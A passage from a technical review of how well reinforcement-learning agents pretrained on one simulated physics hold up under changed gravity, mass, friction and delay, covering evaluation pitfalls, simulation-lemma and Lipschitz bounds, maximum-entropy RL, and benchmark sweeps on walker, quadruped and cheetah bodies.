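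The full table solves this when there are only four tasks. For larger collections, Agarwal and colleagues recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each threshold. A collapsed task shows up as a group of runs that score below even a very low threshold. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes one method as stochastically dominating another if its profile is higher at every threshold, in which case the comparison doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

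Choosing which checkpoint to test can also inflate a score. Jeen and colleagues evaluated their agents every 20,000 steps over a million steps of training and reported results from the checkpoint with the best overall score across seeds, so each method had 50 chances at a high score. If the scores used to choose the checkpoint come from the altered physics, the choice relies on information that nobody would have before deploying the agent there. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting rules of this kind can reverse a comparison. An Atari algorithm called DER looked worse than CURL in published results because CURL's evaluation took maximum scores. Under the same rule, DER scored far above CURL's published figures.

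### What current benchmarks fix and leave open

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest current benchmarks, with more than 60 tasks involving walking robots, robot arms and hands, and teams of agents. Experimenters can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. A persistent change to the robot's body, such as lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, counts as "internal dynamic shift", while wind and ground friction count as "external disturbance".

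For zero-shot transfer, the most important evaluation setting in Robust Gymnasium is when the disturbance applies. In "post-training" evaluation, the disturbance appears only at test time, as it would for an agent pretrained on nominal physics. In "in-training" evaluation, the agent also meets it while learning, which is closer to domain randomisation. Gu and colleagues used post-training evaluation for random noise in observations and actions, and returns fell quickly as the noise grew. But they used in-training evaluation for their main tests of changed gravity, wind and body shape, so a Robust Gymnasium score for altered physics is not necessarily evidence about agents trained only on nominal physics.

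The benchmark from Gu and colleagues has no single robustness score. They usually report performance in the deployment environment, and mention worst-case, average and risk-sensitive measures as alternatives. RRLS is narrower, with six robots, fixed parameter ranges and a default grid of test settings, so its results are much easier to compare between studies. However, its normalised score uses another training method's performance as the target, rather than that of an oracle trained separately at each grid point, so it doesn't show whether performance fell because the agent failed or because the task became harder.

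### When the reference point fails

A poorly trained oracle can score below the best possible return. In the tests by Jeen and colleagues with doubled mass and damping, a version of FB with memory scored 586 on the cheetah, which is 114 per cent of the oracle's 516. Jeen and colleagues suspect that the oracle's training data were poor because the exploration policy that collected them struggled to reach a wide range of states with such a heavy, stiff body.

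A weak oracle makes every agent look better. If the oracle in the invented example had reached only 500 instead of 600, the oracle ratio would rise from 75 to 90 per cent and the normalised return from 70 to 87.5 per cent. The loss attributed to the agent would fall from 150 points to 50, although the agent had not changed. This error probably grows with the size of the shift, since extreme physics makes exploration harder. A curve of oracle ratios could then flatten where agents are losing most.

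Jeen and colleagues note that the ranking of the other agents still holds, because they are all compared with the same faulty reference. A partial fix is to use the best return any agent has achieved in the altered physics as the reference. On the cheetah, this would raise the reference from 516 to 586, and the memory-free FB agent's return of 369 would fall from 72 to 63 per cent of it.

The mass-scaling test in *GEM* failed in a different way on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 66.28 for their method on the ordinary tasks, but every method scored near zero in the mass-scaling test, including a simple agent that copies the actions in the dataset. They concluded that their combination of perturbation and scoring was uninformative for AntMaze. They therefore declined to treat the result as a failure of the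 algorithms, although retention calculated from these scores would suggest an almost total loss of skill.

A test on which everything scores zero can't rank methods or show where performance starts to fall. At the nominal scaling factor of 1.0, the body hasn't changed, so the agent should reproduce its ordinary score, and a zero there would point to a fault in the test. If only the altered settings give zero, the sparse reward may be to blame, because a robot that stops just short of the goal earns as little as one that falls over at the start. Measuring the distance the robot covers towards the goal would distinguish these cases.

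## What can theory guarantee after training on one physics?

Every measure in the previous section requires running the agent in the altered physics. A theoretical guarantee would avoid this by bounding how much return a frozen policy can lose, given how far the physics has changed. The standard result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tightens the bound as far as the lemma's assumptions allow.

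### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares one policy in two environments that share their states and actions. Call the nominal dynamics P and the altered dynamics P̃, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe the change:

ε_R = the largest difference in expected reward, over all states and actions

ε_T = the largest value of Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̃(s′ | s, a)|, over all states and actions

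The sum runs over all next states and is known as the L1 distance. It is 0 when the two versions of the physics agree and 2 when they never lead to the same next state. If V and Ṽ are the policy's expected discounted returns in the two environments, then

|V − Ṽ| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Suppose the rewards stay the same, γ is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.02, so the altered physics moves at most 1 per cent of the probability to different next states at each step. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and the lemma caps the loss at 0.99 × 0.02/(2 × 0.01²) = 99. A policy that earned 100 in the simulator is therefore guaranteed a return of only 1 under the altered physics.

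Lobel and Parr traced this pessimism to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It charges another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced all of it, and it then keeps charging. They instead track the overlap, which is the probability that the two environments still have in common:

overlap = Σ min(P(s′), P̃(s′)) = 1 − (L1 distance)/2

ε_T is divided by 2 because the L1 distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. Both runs start in the same state, so the overlap starts at 1. From any state they share, the next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε_T/2, so at least that fraction of the shared probability remains shared after each step. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. In the example this bound is 0.99ᵗ, or 37 per cent after 100 steps and 13 per cent after 200.

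In the worst case, the probability that is no longer shared earned 1 per step in the simulator and earns nothing in the altered physics. Adding up the discounted losses gives

|V − Ṽ| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which is 100 − 1/0.0199, or about 49.7. This is half the original figure, and no further improvement is possible without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that loses exactly this much. An agent earns 1 per step forever in the nominal environment. In the altered one, each step carries a 1 per cent risk of dropping into a state that earns nothing and has no exit. A walker that sometimes falls over and can't get up would behave like this.

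The example also explains the formula. Discounting by 0.99 has the same effect on the expected return as a 1 per cent chance, at every step, that the episode ends. The altered physics adds a second 1 per cent risk, and together they act like a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which shortens the agent's effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. In this worst case, a reward after 10 steps loses about 10 per cent of its value and one after 200 steps loses 87 per cent, so tasks with distant rewards can lose more from the same change in physics.

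Robot experiments usually report the undiscounted return of a fixed-length episode. For 1,000 steps and the same ε_T, the older style of bound allows a loss of 4,995 points, although only 1,000 are available, while the tight version allows a loss of 900.

### From a policy's loss to its regret

These bounds compare one policy's performance in two environments. Anyone deploying a frozen agent also wants to know its regret, which is how far it falls short of an oracle in the altered physics. Lobel and Parr show that regret is at most twice the bound if the frozen policy is optimal in the nominal environment.

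The simulator can undervalue the oracle's policy by up to 49.7 and overvalue the frozen policy by up to 49.7, compared with what each earns in the altered physics. These errors can add up, so the cap on regret is about 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

An invented example shows that much of this loss can occur. An agent chooses between two machines. Machine A gives a reward of 1 per step and, only in the simulator, has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently at each step, so it is worth 50.3 in the simulator and 100 in reality. Machine B gives 0.51 per step and has the same risk of breaking down, but only in reality, so it is worth 51 in the simulator and 25.6 in reality. The simulator's error never exceeds ε_T = 0.02, yet an agent trained in it chooses B and loses about 74 points.

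### Why a gram of extra mass counts as a total change

An L1 error of 0.02 is also far smaller than anything a typical physics simulator would produce. Such simulators are mostly deterministic, so each state and action lead to one next state. If a simulated force of 10 newtons pushes a 10-kilogram block from rest for 0.01 seconds, the block ends up moving at 0.01 metres per second. With one extra gram of mass, it moves about a millionth of a metre per second more slowly.

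That is a different state, however close, so the two distributions don't overlap and ε_T is 2. Doubling the block's mass also gives 2. With γ = 0.99, the tight bound then allows a loss of 99 out of 100 and guarantees only the first step's reward, whether the change in mass is small or large.

Random noise in the dynamics makes the next-state distributions under the original and altered physics overlap, but the noise has to be large compared with the shift. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an L1 error of 0.02 corresponds to a shift in the mean of only 0.025σ. If the altered physics shifts the mean by more than that, even the weak guarantee in the example stops applying.

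*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends that measures for continuous states take into account the distance between states, as the Wasserstein distance does. This is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic predictions it is the distance between them, so an extra gram counts for much less than an extra tonne. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) uses the largest Wasserstein distance between two sets of dynamics to bound the loss of a policy that is optimal for an approximate model.

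Where the error occurs also matters. Dann and colleagues argue that a simulator mainly needs to be accurate in the states that relevant policies reach. If a walker never bends its knee past 90 degrees, an error in the simulated knee beyond that angle doesn't affect its performance, although the error may determine ε_T. The average prediction error can instead understate the problem, because a simulator can be right 99 per cent of the time and still be wrong about one transition that a policy uses repeatedly.

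### Measuring the error as a distance

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives a distance-based bound for deterministic dynamics. The paper studies policies trained inside a learned world model, but its lemma applies to any two deterministic environments that meet its conditions, which can include a simulator and an environment with altered physics.

The bound uses the Lipschitz constants L_f, L_π and L_r, which limit how much the dynamics, policy and reward, respectively, can magnify a difference in their inputs. The error ε_dyn is the largest distance between the next states that the two environments produce from the same state and action.

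Run the policy in both environments from the same starting state. After one step the two runs are at most ε_dyn apart. At the next step, the dynamics can magnify this gap, and the policy can add to it by choosing different actions in the two runs. Together they multiply the gap by at most

K = L_f(1 + L_π)

and the difference in physics then adds another ε_dyn. If γK is below 1, discounting shrinks future rewards faster than the gap can grow, and the total stays finite. With identical reward functions,

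|V − Ṽ| ≤ ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π)/((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

If γ = 0.99, L_f = 0.75, L_π = 0.2 and L_r = 1, then K = 0.9, and an error of 0.001 per step can cause a loss of at most 1.1 points out of 100. The L1 bound for the same deterministic system would allow a loss of up to 99 points.

Timor and colleagues tested their bound in 525 configurations. It held in all of them but was usually very loose. In the median case, the bound was about 29 times the actual loss on a standard family of linear control problems and 286 times on synthetic environments. In a few cases the loss came within 0.1 per cent of the bound, so the bound can't be tightened much by dividing it by a constant.

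The larger obstacle is the condition γK < 1, which requires K to stay below about 1.01 when γ = 0.99. A block sliding without friction has an L_f of at least 1, because two blocks that start a centimetre apart are still a centimetre apart one step later. L_π then has to be below about 0.01, so the policy can barely react to the state. Timor and colleagues leave the case of γK ≥ 1, which includes many controllers that work well, as an open question.

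The condition rules them out because L_π measures only how strongly a policy reacts to a difference in state. A policy that pushes the robot back towards its path has the same L_π as one that pushes it away equally hard.

### What feedback can correct

A one-dimensional example shows how much this leaves out. Let x be the distance from a balanced position, u the agent's action and b the strength of its motor:

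x′ = 1.1x + bu

Without any action, x grows by 10 per cent per step. In nominal physics b is 1, and the policy u = −1.1x returns the system to zero in a single step. With a different motor and the same frozen policy,

x′ = 1.1(1 − b)x

The distance still shrinks at every step as long as 1.1(1 − b) is between −1 and 1, which is true for b between about 0.09 and 1.91. The policy would still bring the system back if the motor lost 90 per cent of its strength. At half strength, x goes from 4 to 2.2, then 1.21, then 0.67.

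The agent is robust because it chooses each action from the current state. If it instead replayed the actions that worked in the simulator, which from x = 4 are −4.4 followed by zeros, then with the weaker motor x would drop only to 2.2. It would then grow by 10 per cent per step, reaching about 15 after 20 more steps.

The Lipschitz bound doesn't apply to this system because L_f and L_π are both 1.1, which makes K 2.31. But when b is 0.5, the dynamics and the policy together multiply x by 0.55, and that factor determines whether the system recovers. A useful guarantee therefore has to be based on the policy and the altered physics together.

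Real motors also have limited force. If |u| can't exceed 1, the strongest push changes x by b per step, while the instability adds 0.1|x|. The system can recover only if |x| is below 10b, so halving b from 1 to 0.5 shrinks the recoverable range from |x| < 10 to |x| < 5.

With the weak motor, the policy still succeeds on a task that stays near x = 4, though from there it needs 15 steps instead of 5 to get close enough to zero to stop pushing at full strength. It fails on a task that reaches x = 8. The policy would recover from 8 with the nominal motor, but with the weak one x rises to 8.3, then 8.63, and is almost 13 after ten steps.

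An oracle trained with the weak motor would fail from x = 8 too, because it couldn't push any harder. A behaviour foundation model could therefore succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other with the same networks and motor.

Delay is much more dangerous for this policy than a weak motor. If its commands take effect one step late, the system follows

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ − 1.1xₜ₋₁

and swings back and forth with an amplitude that grows by about 5 per cent per step, even though the motor has its nominal strength. The gentler policy u = −0.5x would survive the same delay, and its swings would shrink by about 29 per cent per step. In nominal physics it is slower, since it removes only 40 per cent of the distance per step. Training that rewards a quick return to zero would pick the stronger reaction and with it the policy that a delay destabilises.

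### Robustness from maximum-entropy training

Nominal training would give more robust agents if its objective happened to favour the policies that survive a change. Researchers had long suspected that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this. It rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random:

J_MaxEnt(π; P, r) = E[Σ (r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s)))]

H is the entropy, which is zero for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state and highest for one that picks uniformly at random. The coefficient α, also called the temperature, sets how much weight the objective gives to entropy. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for robot control, maximises this objective.

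Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, connected it to the worst-case return over an uncertainty set of possible dynamics. (When Agrawal and colleagues search for a robust task vector, they face a worst-case problem of the same form.) For episodes of T steps with positive rewards and α = 1, the theorem applies maximum-entropy training in the nominal physics to a pessimistic reward:

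r̄ = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a)

The logarithm punishes very low rewards heavily. The entropy term favours states where the next state is hard to predict, because an adversary gains less by disturbing them. According to the theorem,

worst-case return ≥ T × exp(J_MaxEnt(π; P, r̄))

The proof first rewrites the return under altered dynamics as an average over nominal runs, each weighted by how much more or less likely the altered dynamics make it. Taking logarithms turns these weights into terms that look like changes to the reward, so an adversary who alters the physics can be treated as one who alters rewards within a budget. Replacing the budget with a penalty and solving for the worst case gives the entropy terms of J_MaxEnt.

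The uncertainty set contains all dynamics P̃ for which

E[Σ log ∬ P(s′ | s, a)/P̃(s′ | s, a) da ds′] ≤ ε

with the outer sum running over the steps of the episode. The ratio becomes large when P̃ makes a normal transition very unlikely. The budget ε applies to the average over the policy's nominal runs, so an adversary can make a few large changes or many small ones. Eysenbach and Levine also prove, for discrete actions, that ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy. A more random policy therefore comes with a larger budget.

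However, the printed inequality can't be used to calculate a guaranteed return. If every step earns a reward of 1, the return is T in any physics, but with discrete states and actions the right-hand side exceeds T whenever the policy has any entropy. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) note in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that earlier formulations neglected either the temperature or the adversary's budget, and their own bounds subtract ε. For a fixed budget, subtracting ε makes the guaranteed return much smaller but doesn't change which policy maximises the bound, so the bound still supports maximum-entropy training as a method.

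### Which physical changes does the theorem cover?

Eysenbach and Levine work out the uncertainty set for a one-dimensional system with normally distributed noise. States and actions run from −10 to 10, and the nominal noise has a standard deviation of 1. The adversary raises it to √2 and shifts the next state by β. With the budget counted per step, the set allows every shift for which

β²/2 + log(8√π) + log(20) ≤ ε/T

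The two constants come to about 5.65, so a budget of 7.65 per step would cover shifts of up to 2.

But the adversary has to increase the noise. Eysenbach and Levine point out that the penalty is infinite if the altered dynamics have the same variance as the nominal ones. The set therefore excludes a heavier body with unchanged noise, however small the extra mass. It also excludes the unaltered dynamics for the same reason, so it is a strange description of "similar" physics.

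The theorem also requires the dynamics to have finite entropy. A deterministic simulator with continuous states doesn't meet this condition, because its next state has no spread. The same difficulty makes the L1 version of the simulation lemma uninformative. Both results compare the probabilities of next states, and in deterministic physics a slight change leaves the old and new distributions with no overlap.

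Eysenbach and Levine name further limits. They haven't related their set to the more standard ones in robust control, and maximum-entropy agents may not be robust to those. The pessimistic reward is hard to compute unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere, in which case its second term is a constant. Users have to choose α, and robustness appeared only when α was fairly large.

### Experiments with maximum-entropy agents

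Maximum-entropy agents coped with several changes in practice, though the theorem may be narrow. In the most relevant test, Eysenbach and Levine trained SAC with small and large values of α, then changed the simulated robots' masses and ran 30 episodes for each of five seeds. With a large α, SAC was at least competitive with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two considerably more complicated methods that train against an adversary.

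They also trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal, then moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps of a test episode. Agents with different values of α all did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest α coped with large displacements. In another test, they put a barrier of three 3-centimetre blocks across the usual route. An agent trained with α = 0.01 often found a way around it, while one trained with α = 0.00001, which is practically ordinary reinforcement learning, almost always hit it.

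In a third task, an arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both kinds of agent succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and beyond that neither agent did.

The mass test is the best evidence about altered physics, because barriers and moved holes change the layout but not the robot's body. The obstacle results also depend on trying different routes. An agent that picks its route at random will find an open one on some attempts, but a robot that gets only one attempt may not.

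Random actions alone don't explain the results. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine added noise to an ordinary agent's actions. The noisy agent could get around a new obstacle, but it also strayed into areas with a heavy penalty. The maximum-entropy agent acted precisely near those areas and more randomly where there was room.

### Later tests and limits

Ashlag and colleagues proved that no entropy bonus can exactly reproduce a worst-case return over altered dynamics. If the reward is the same everywhere, changing the dynamics can't change the return, so the correct bonus is zero. A bonus that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics can't change with the reward, so it must then be zero for every reward. An exact method therefore has to depend on the reward, and entropy can at best provide a lower bound.

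They also studied a bonus for state entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its time over many states. Policy entropy tends to add variation around one main route, while state entropy encourages the agent to use several. In a grid world, they trained agents without obstacles and then blocked part of the grid with a large wall. Over 25 seeds, with 200 test episodes each, agents trained with state entropy did much better than agents trained with only policy entropy. When they scattered small obstacles instead, both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more.

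The algorithm has to estimate state entropy from sample episodes, though. When Ashlag and colleagues used only a few episodes per estimate, agents trained with state entropy could be less robust than those trained with policy entropy. Their nominal returns hardly changed, so only a test in the altered environment would have revealed the problem.

Maximum-entropy training can also keep an agent away from danger, according to Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) in *Viability of Future Actions*. In a grid world with four moves, a safe agent in the open can choose any of them, so its maximum entropy is log 4, or 1.39. At the edge of a cliff only three moves are safe, and the maximum drops to log 3, or 1.10. A high temperature therefore makes the agent take a longer path further from the edge, where it can tolerate more noise in its actions.

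This resembles the margin in the motor example, where an agent that stays near x = 4 survives a loss of strength that is fatal at x = 8. However, Massiani and colleagues tested stronger action noise, and the agent also needs a large enough penalty for failure. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) likewise found better robustness to noise in the agent's observations. Neither result shows that an agent can handle a permanently heavier body.

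Randomness can also hurt performance when a task demands precision. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, trained agents to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path. SAC learned the task with simplified dynamics but always failed with realistic ones. PPO, which they used for comparison because it lacks the maximum-entropy objective, succeeded with the realistic dynamics. Each agent flew in the same physics it trained in, so transfer did not cause SAC's failure.

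They explain it with a small example. One choice leads to a state where a tenth of the possible actions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn −20. Another leads to a state where every action earns −1. The first state is clearly better for an agent that can act precisely. But with α = 1, SAC chooses the second, because the larger entropy bonus for acting at random there outweighs the difference in reward. Including the bonus, the first state has a value of about −0.6 and the second about −0.3.

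Regular behaviour can also be robust. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) modifies SAC to make the agent's sequences of actions more predictable, which produced steadier, more repetitive gaits. In simulated locomotion tasks, the agents also coped better with changes in mass than agents trained with earlier methods. The method keeps SAC's usual entropy bonus, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of less randomness, but it does show that making actions less predictable isn't the only way to prepare a policy for a change in mass.

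## How much do agents pretrained on one physics lose in simulation?

We can't calculate from the bounds in the previous section how much return a frozen agent keeps on a heavier body, so researchers have to measure it. Agrawal and colleagues made the most relevant measurements, testing three simulated bodies under nine physical changes, including the heavier walker. The standard agent's loss depended heavily on the body and the task. It got almost no return on a cheetah with stiff joints, but a four-legged robot's natural stability partly offset the change when the robot only had to stand or walk.

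### How the sweep worked

Agrawal and colleagues took their training data from ExORL, a public collection of recorded steps from agents that explored simulated bodies without reward. They pretrained FB networks on a million steps per body, all from nominal physics. For the walker they did this three times, with data from the exploration methods RND, APS and PROTO. For the other two bodies they used only RND data.

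Each body had four tasks. The walker had to stand, walk, run and flip. The quadruped, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, had to stand, walk, run and jump. The cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, had to walk and run forwards and backwards. Its target speed was about 2 metres per second for walking forwards and 10 for running. With three physical changes per body, there are 36 combinations of task and change, or 60 if the walker's three training sets count separately.

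The standard agent, which Agrawal and colleagues call FB-IL (IL for imitation learning), received four demonstrations of each task in nominal physics. It first set the task vector *z* to the average of B over the demonstrated states, then adjusted *z* for 3,000 optimisation steps to match the demonstrator's actions as closely as possible. After that, *z* stayed fixed along with the networks. The researchers ran the policy for 100 episodes at every level of every change, and repeated this with five random seeds.

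They compared FB-IL with two variants of their own, RBFM-Light and RBFM-Heavy. Both use the same networks and demonstrations, but they search for a *z* that should still work in unfavourable physics. Neither receives data from the altered physics.

The paper plots returns as curves and gives no table of values, so its results are better for comparing tasks and methods than for calculating exact percentages.

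| Body | Largest change | Result for the standard agent, FB-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Gravity 35% stronger | Fell furthest behind the robust variants on flip |
| Walker | Every body part twice as heavy | Fell furthest behind on flip |
| Walker | 30 newton-metres of friction in each joint | Declined steadily, as the robust variants did, but ended lower |
| Quadruped | Sideways pull of 7.5 m/s² | Declined more steeply than the robust variants, with the largest gaps on run and jump |
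| Quadruped | Floor takes 0.25 s to build up its push | Declined more steeply, with the largest gaps on run and jump |
| Quadruped | Commands clipped to ±0.3 | Fell behind at moderate limits, then collapsed along with every other method |
| Cheetah | Motors 30% weaker | Fell behind from the smallest reduction |
| Cheetah | 25 newton-metres of friction in each joint | Dropped to almost zero at moderate friction |
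| Cheetah | Joint range cut to 60% | Stayed below RBFM-Heavy throughout and varied more between runs |

### Fast movements are the most fragile

Performance generally fell more in flipping, running and jumping than in standing and walking. If gravity is 35 per cent stronger, a walker that starts a flip with the same speed and spin spends 26 per cent less time in the air. It turns 267 degrees instead of 360, so it may land in a pose that it can't recover from. A standing walker doesn't have to finish a movement before landing, so if its knee sags, it can correct the error over many time steps.

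Soft ground causes a similar problem for the quadruped. Its fast gaits depend on short, sharp pushes against the floor. If the floor responds slowly, a foot can leave the ground before receiving the full push. Standing needs only a steady force, which a soft floor can still supply. Four legs also give the robot a stable base when it stands or walks, which Agrawal and colleagues suggest makes up for part of the mismatch in physics.

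On the cheetah, the three methods differed clearly in performance on all four tasks and under all three changes in physics. Agrawal and colleagues think this is because the cheetah's fast gait keeps the demonstrations within a narrow range of movements, so even a small change in physics takes the agent outside that range. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by giving the agent slower or more varied demonstrations.

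The cheetah's results also show that total motor strength predicts the loss poorly. Its strongest motor, at the back thigh, can produce 120 newton-metres, and its weakest, at the front foot, only 30. A motor has to overcome joint friction before it can accelerate the joint, so 25 newton-metres of friction leaves the back thigh with 95, or 79 per cent of its strength, and the front foot with 5, or 17 per cent. Across all six joints, friction uses 150 of the 450 newton-metres available, or a third.

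Weakening every motor by 30 per cent removes almost as much in total, but leaves every joint with the same 70 per cent of its strength. FB-IL's performance dropped to almost zero well before friction reached its maximum. One likely reason is that friction changes the balance between the joints, so the old commands no longer produce the old gait at any speed. Friction also resists a joint each time it reverses direction, which happens on every stride of a fast gait.

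The three bodies are harder to compare because their largest changes differ in size. Doubling the mass and rotational inertia of every part has roughly the same effect as halving the strength of every motor, apart from joint damping. By that measure, the walker's largest change in mass was much bigger than the cheetah's 30 per cent loss of motor strength. But the cheetah already showed a gap between FB-IL and the robust variants at the first reduction in strength, so the size of the change doesn't explain the cheetah's fragility.

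A change in dynamics can also involve more than its name suggests. Agrawal and colleagues add a sideways pull of 7.5 m/s² to normal gravity, which makes the combined pull √(9.81² + 7.5²), or about 12.3 m/s². The quadruped therefore has to cope with a pull that is 26 per cent stronger as well as tilted. Its reward multiplies a score for staying upright by a score for the movement, so if it leans against the pull to keep its balance, it may lose reward on all four tasks even when leaning is sensible.

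### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Agrawal and colleagues report many steady declines, but they partly chose the ranges to produce them. They set the walker's gravity range so that all four tasks would get steadily worse. Three other ranges end shortly before an abrupt failure. The cheetah's performance collapsed when its motors were 40 per cent weaker, so they stopped short of that. They also kept at least 60 per cent of its joint range, because anything less makes normal running physically impossible. For the quadruped, a sideways pull above about 8 m/s² made the robot fall into positions in which the simulator became unstable.

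Other collapses happened inside the tested ranges, such as those from the cheetah's joint friction and the quadruped's clipped commands. Clipping doesn't affect a gait until the limit drops below the largest commands that the gait uses. For example, a command of 0.2 passes unchanged through a limit of ±0.3, while weakening the motors by 30 per cent would have reduced its effect to that of 0.14. Once the limit is low enough, clipping removes the strongest pushes, which a jump needs most.

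An average can also make sudden failures look gradual. Suppose a walker scores 900 points in an episode if it stays up and 100 if it falls. If it never falls at its normal weight, falls in a quarter of episodes with some extra mass, and falls in half with more, its mean return drops smoothly from 900 to 700 to 500. The return in each episode is still either 900 or 100. Someone who wants to use the robot would need to know how often it falls, and a mean return over 100 episodes doesn't show that.

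The choice of *z* also affects how suddenly performance drops. RBFM-Heavy has a robustness setting, ε, and a larger ε guards against a wider range of possible dynamics. Agrawal and colleagues tested five values of ε from 0.2 to 1.0 on the quadruped's jump as the ground got softer. With a large ε, the robot's return was slightly lower on normal ground but fell more slowly as the ground softened, whereas with a small ε it fell sharply.

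All five versions used the same frozen networks, so neither the body nor the pretraining determines the point where performance drops sharply. A policy that does well in nominal physics can be closer to that point than a slightly worse policy from the same model, so nominal return alone isn't enough to tell which is closer.

### How much of the loss comes from the task vector

In most combinations, RBFM-Heavy earned the highest return under altered physics, RBFM-Light came second, and FB-IL lost the most. The gap grew as the changes in physics got larger. The three were competitive in nominal physics, so a higher starting level does not explain the robust variants' advantage.

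This comparison partly makes up for the lack of an oracle in the study. If RBFM-Heavy scores higher than FB-IL on the same altered body, then a higher score is possible on that body, and the frozen networks already contain a policy that achieves it. Suppose FB-IL scored 50 points on a stiff cheetah and RBFM-Heavy scored 400. FB-IL's choice of *z* would then account for at least 350 points of its loss. The true figure could be larger because an oracle might score above 400.

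On the stiff cheetah, Agrawal and colleagues found that RBFM-Heavy kept running at friction levels where FB-IL earned almost nothing, so most of FB-IL's failure there was avoidable without training the networks further. Every method collapsed under clipped commands, so the comparison doesn't show whether that failure was avoidable. The task may have become impossible, as Agrawal and colleagues suspect, or all the policies they tried may have been unsuitable. Training an oracle with the clipped commands would show which explanation is right.

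Agrawal and colleagues also compared these agents with DRBC and BE-DROIL, two methods that learn one task at a time from demonstrations and guard against altered dynamics. They ran this comparison only on the walker with extra mass. At normal and moderately increased mass, all three agents based on the pretrained model did much better than both methods. At higher mass, BE-DROIL matched or slightly outperformed FB-IL, but the two RBFM variants stayed ahead of BE-DROIL.

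FB-IL's large lead at normal weight therefore did not guarantee a lead on a much heavier body. Pretraining on a million steps gave it better movements to start from, but a method designed for altered dynamics kept more of its own performance. Combining the two gave the best results.

The pretrained model also saves a lot of time per task:

| Method | Time to obtain a policy for one task |
|---|---|
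| FB-IL | 1 minute |
| RBFM-Light | 5 minutes |
| RBFM-Heavy | 10 minutes |
| DRBC | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| BE-DROIL | 6 hours 10 minutes |

Pretraining took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Pretraining followed by RBFM-Heavy would be slower than either single-task method for two tasks, but faster from the third task onwards. This comparison leaves out the time needed to collect a million exploratory steps.

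### How much nominal data the agent needs

Agrawal and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data in one test, the walker's flip with joint friction. After pretraining on 100,000 steps, returns were erratic and no method was clearly best. Results were steadier with 500,000 steps, and with a million the three methods' returns differed consistently.

The model with 100,000 steps also scored much lower than the one with 500,000 on standing, walking, running and flipping during pretraining. It had less skill to lose, so its erratic returns under friction are weak evidence about robustness.

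An agent can't learn how friction affects movement from more data collected under one physics, but that data can give the model a wider range of competent policies. Some of these may tolerate friction by chance, and the robust variants can only find such a policy if the model contains one. With only one task and one physical change tested, we can't tell how much data other cases would need or whether the benefit continues beyond a million steps.

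The source of the data mattered less. When Agrawal and colleagues repeated the walker tests with APS and PROTO data, the three methods ranked much as they had with RND data.

### Weaknesses of the sweep

A pretrained behaviour foundation model produced the demonstrations. This favours FB-IL and the robust variants over DRBC and BE-DROIL, because FB-IL and the robust variants search among policies of the same kind as the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator was the same network, some *z* reproduces it exactly. The single-task methods had to learn a policy from scratch from a few recordings, which may explain part of their deficit at normal weight. The results could be different with a human or a separately trained expert, who might move in ways that no *z* can reproduce.

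Agrawal and colleagues selected one pretrained checkpoint by its score in nominal physics, then used the five seeds only to repeat the search for *z*. Their confidence intervals therefore leave out variation between pretraining runs. The walker tests with three training sets are somewhat reassuring, because those networks were pretrained separately and gave the same ranking. There is no similar check for the quadruped and cheetah results.

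FB-IL varied most between seeds on the walker at severe settings, and it varied more than RBFM-Heavy when the cheetah's joints had less room to move. Within the limits above, this spread indicates that searches starting from the same networks found task vectors that performed very differently on the altered body. A single search could easily make FB-IL look much more or less robust than it usually is.

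Agrawal and colleagues chose the robustness setting, ε = 0.8, after testing RBFM-Heavy on the quadruped's jump on soft ground, then used it in all their experiments. That combination is one of the 36 in the results, so for it they relied on returns from altered physics, which a user wouldn't have before deployment. The other 35 are a fairer test because the setting came from a different task, body or physical change. FB-IL has no such setting, so the choice doesn't affect its results.

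The sweep also changes one parameter at a time, so it doesn't test combinations such as added friction and weakened motors, which could be worse together. At full strength, a cheetah's front-foot motor can only just overcome 25 newton-metres of friction. After a 30 per cent loss of strength, it has 21 newton-metres left and can't overcome that friction.

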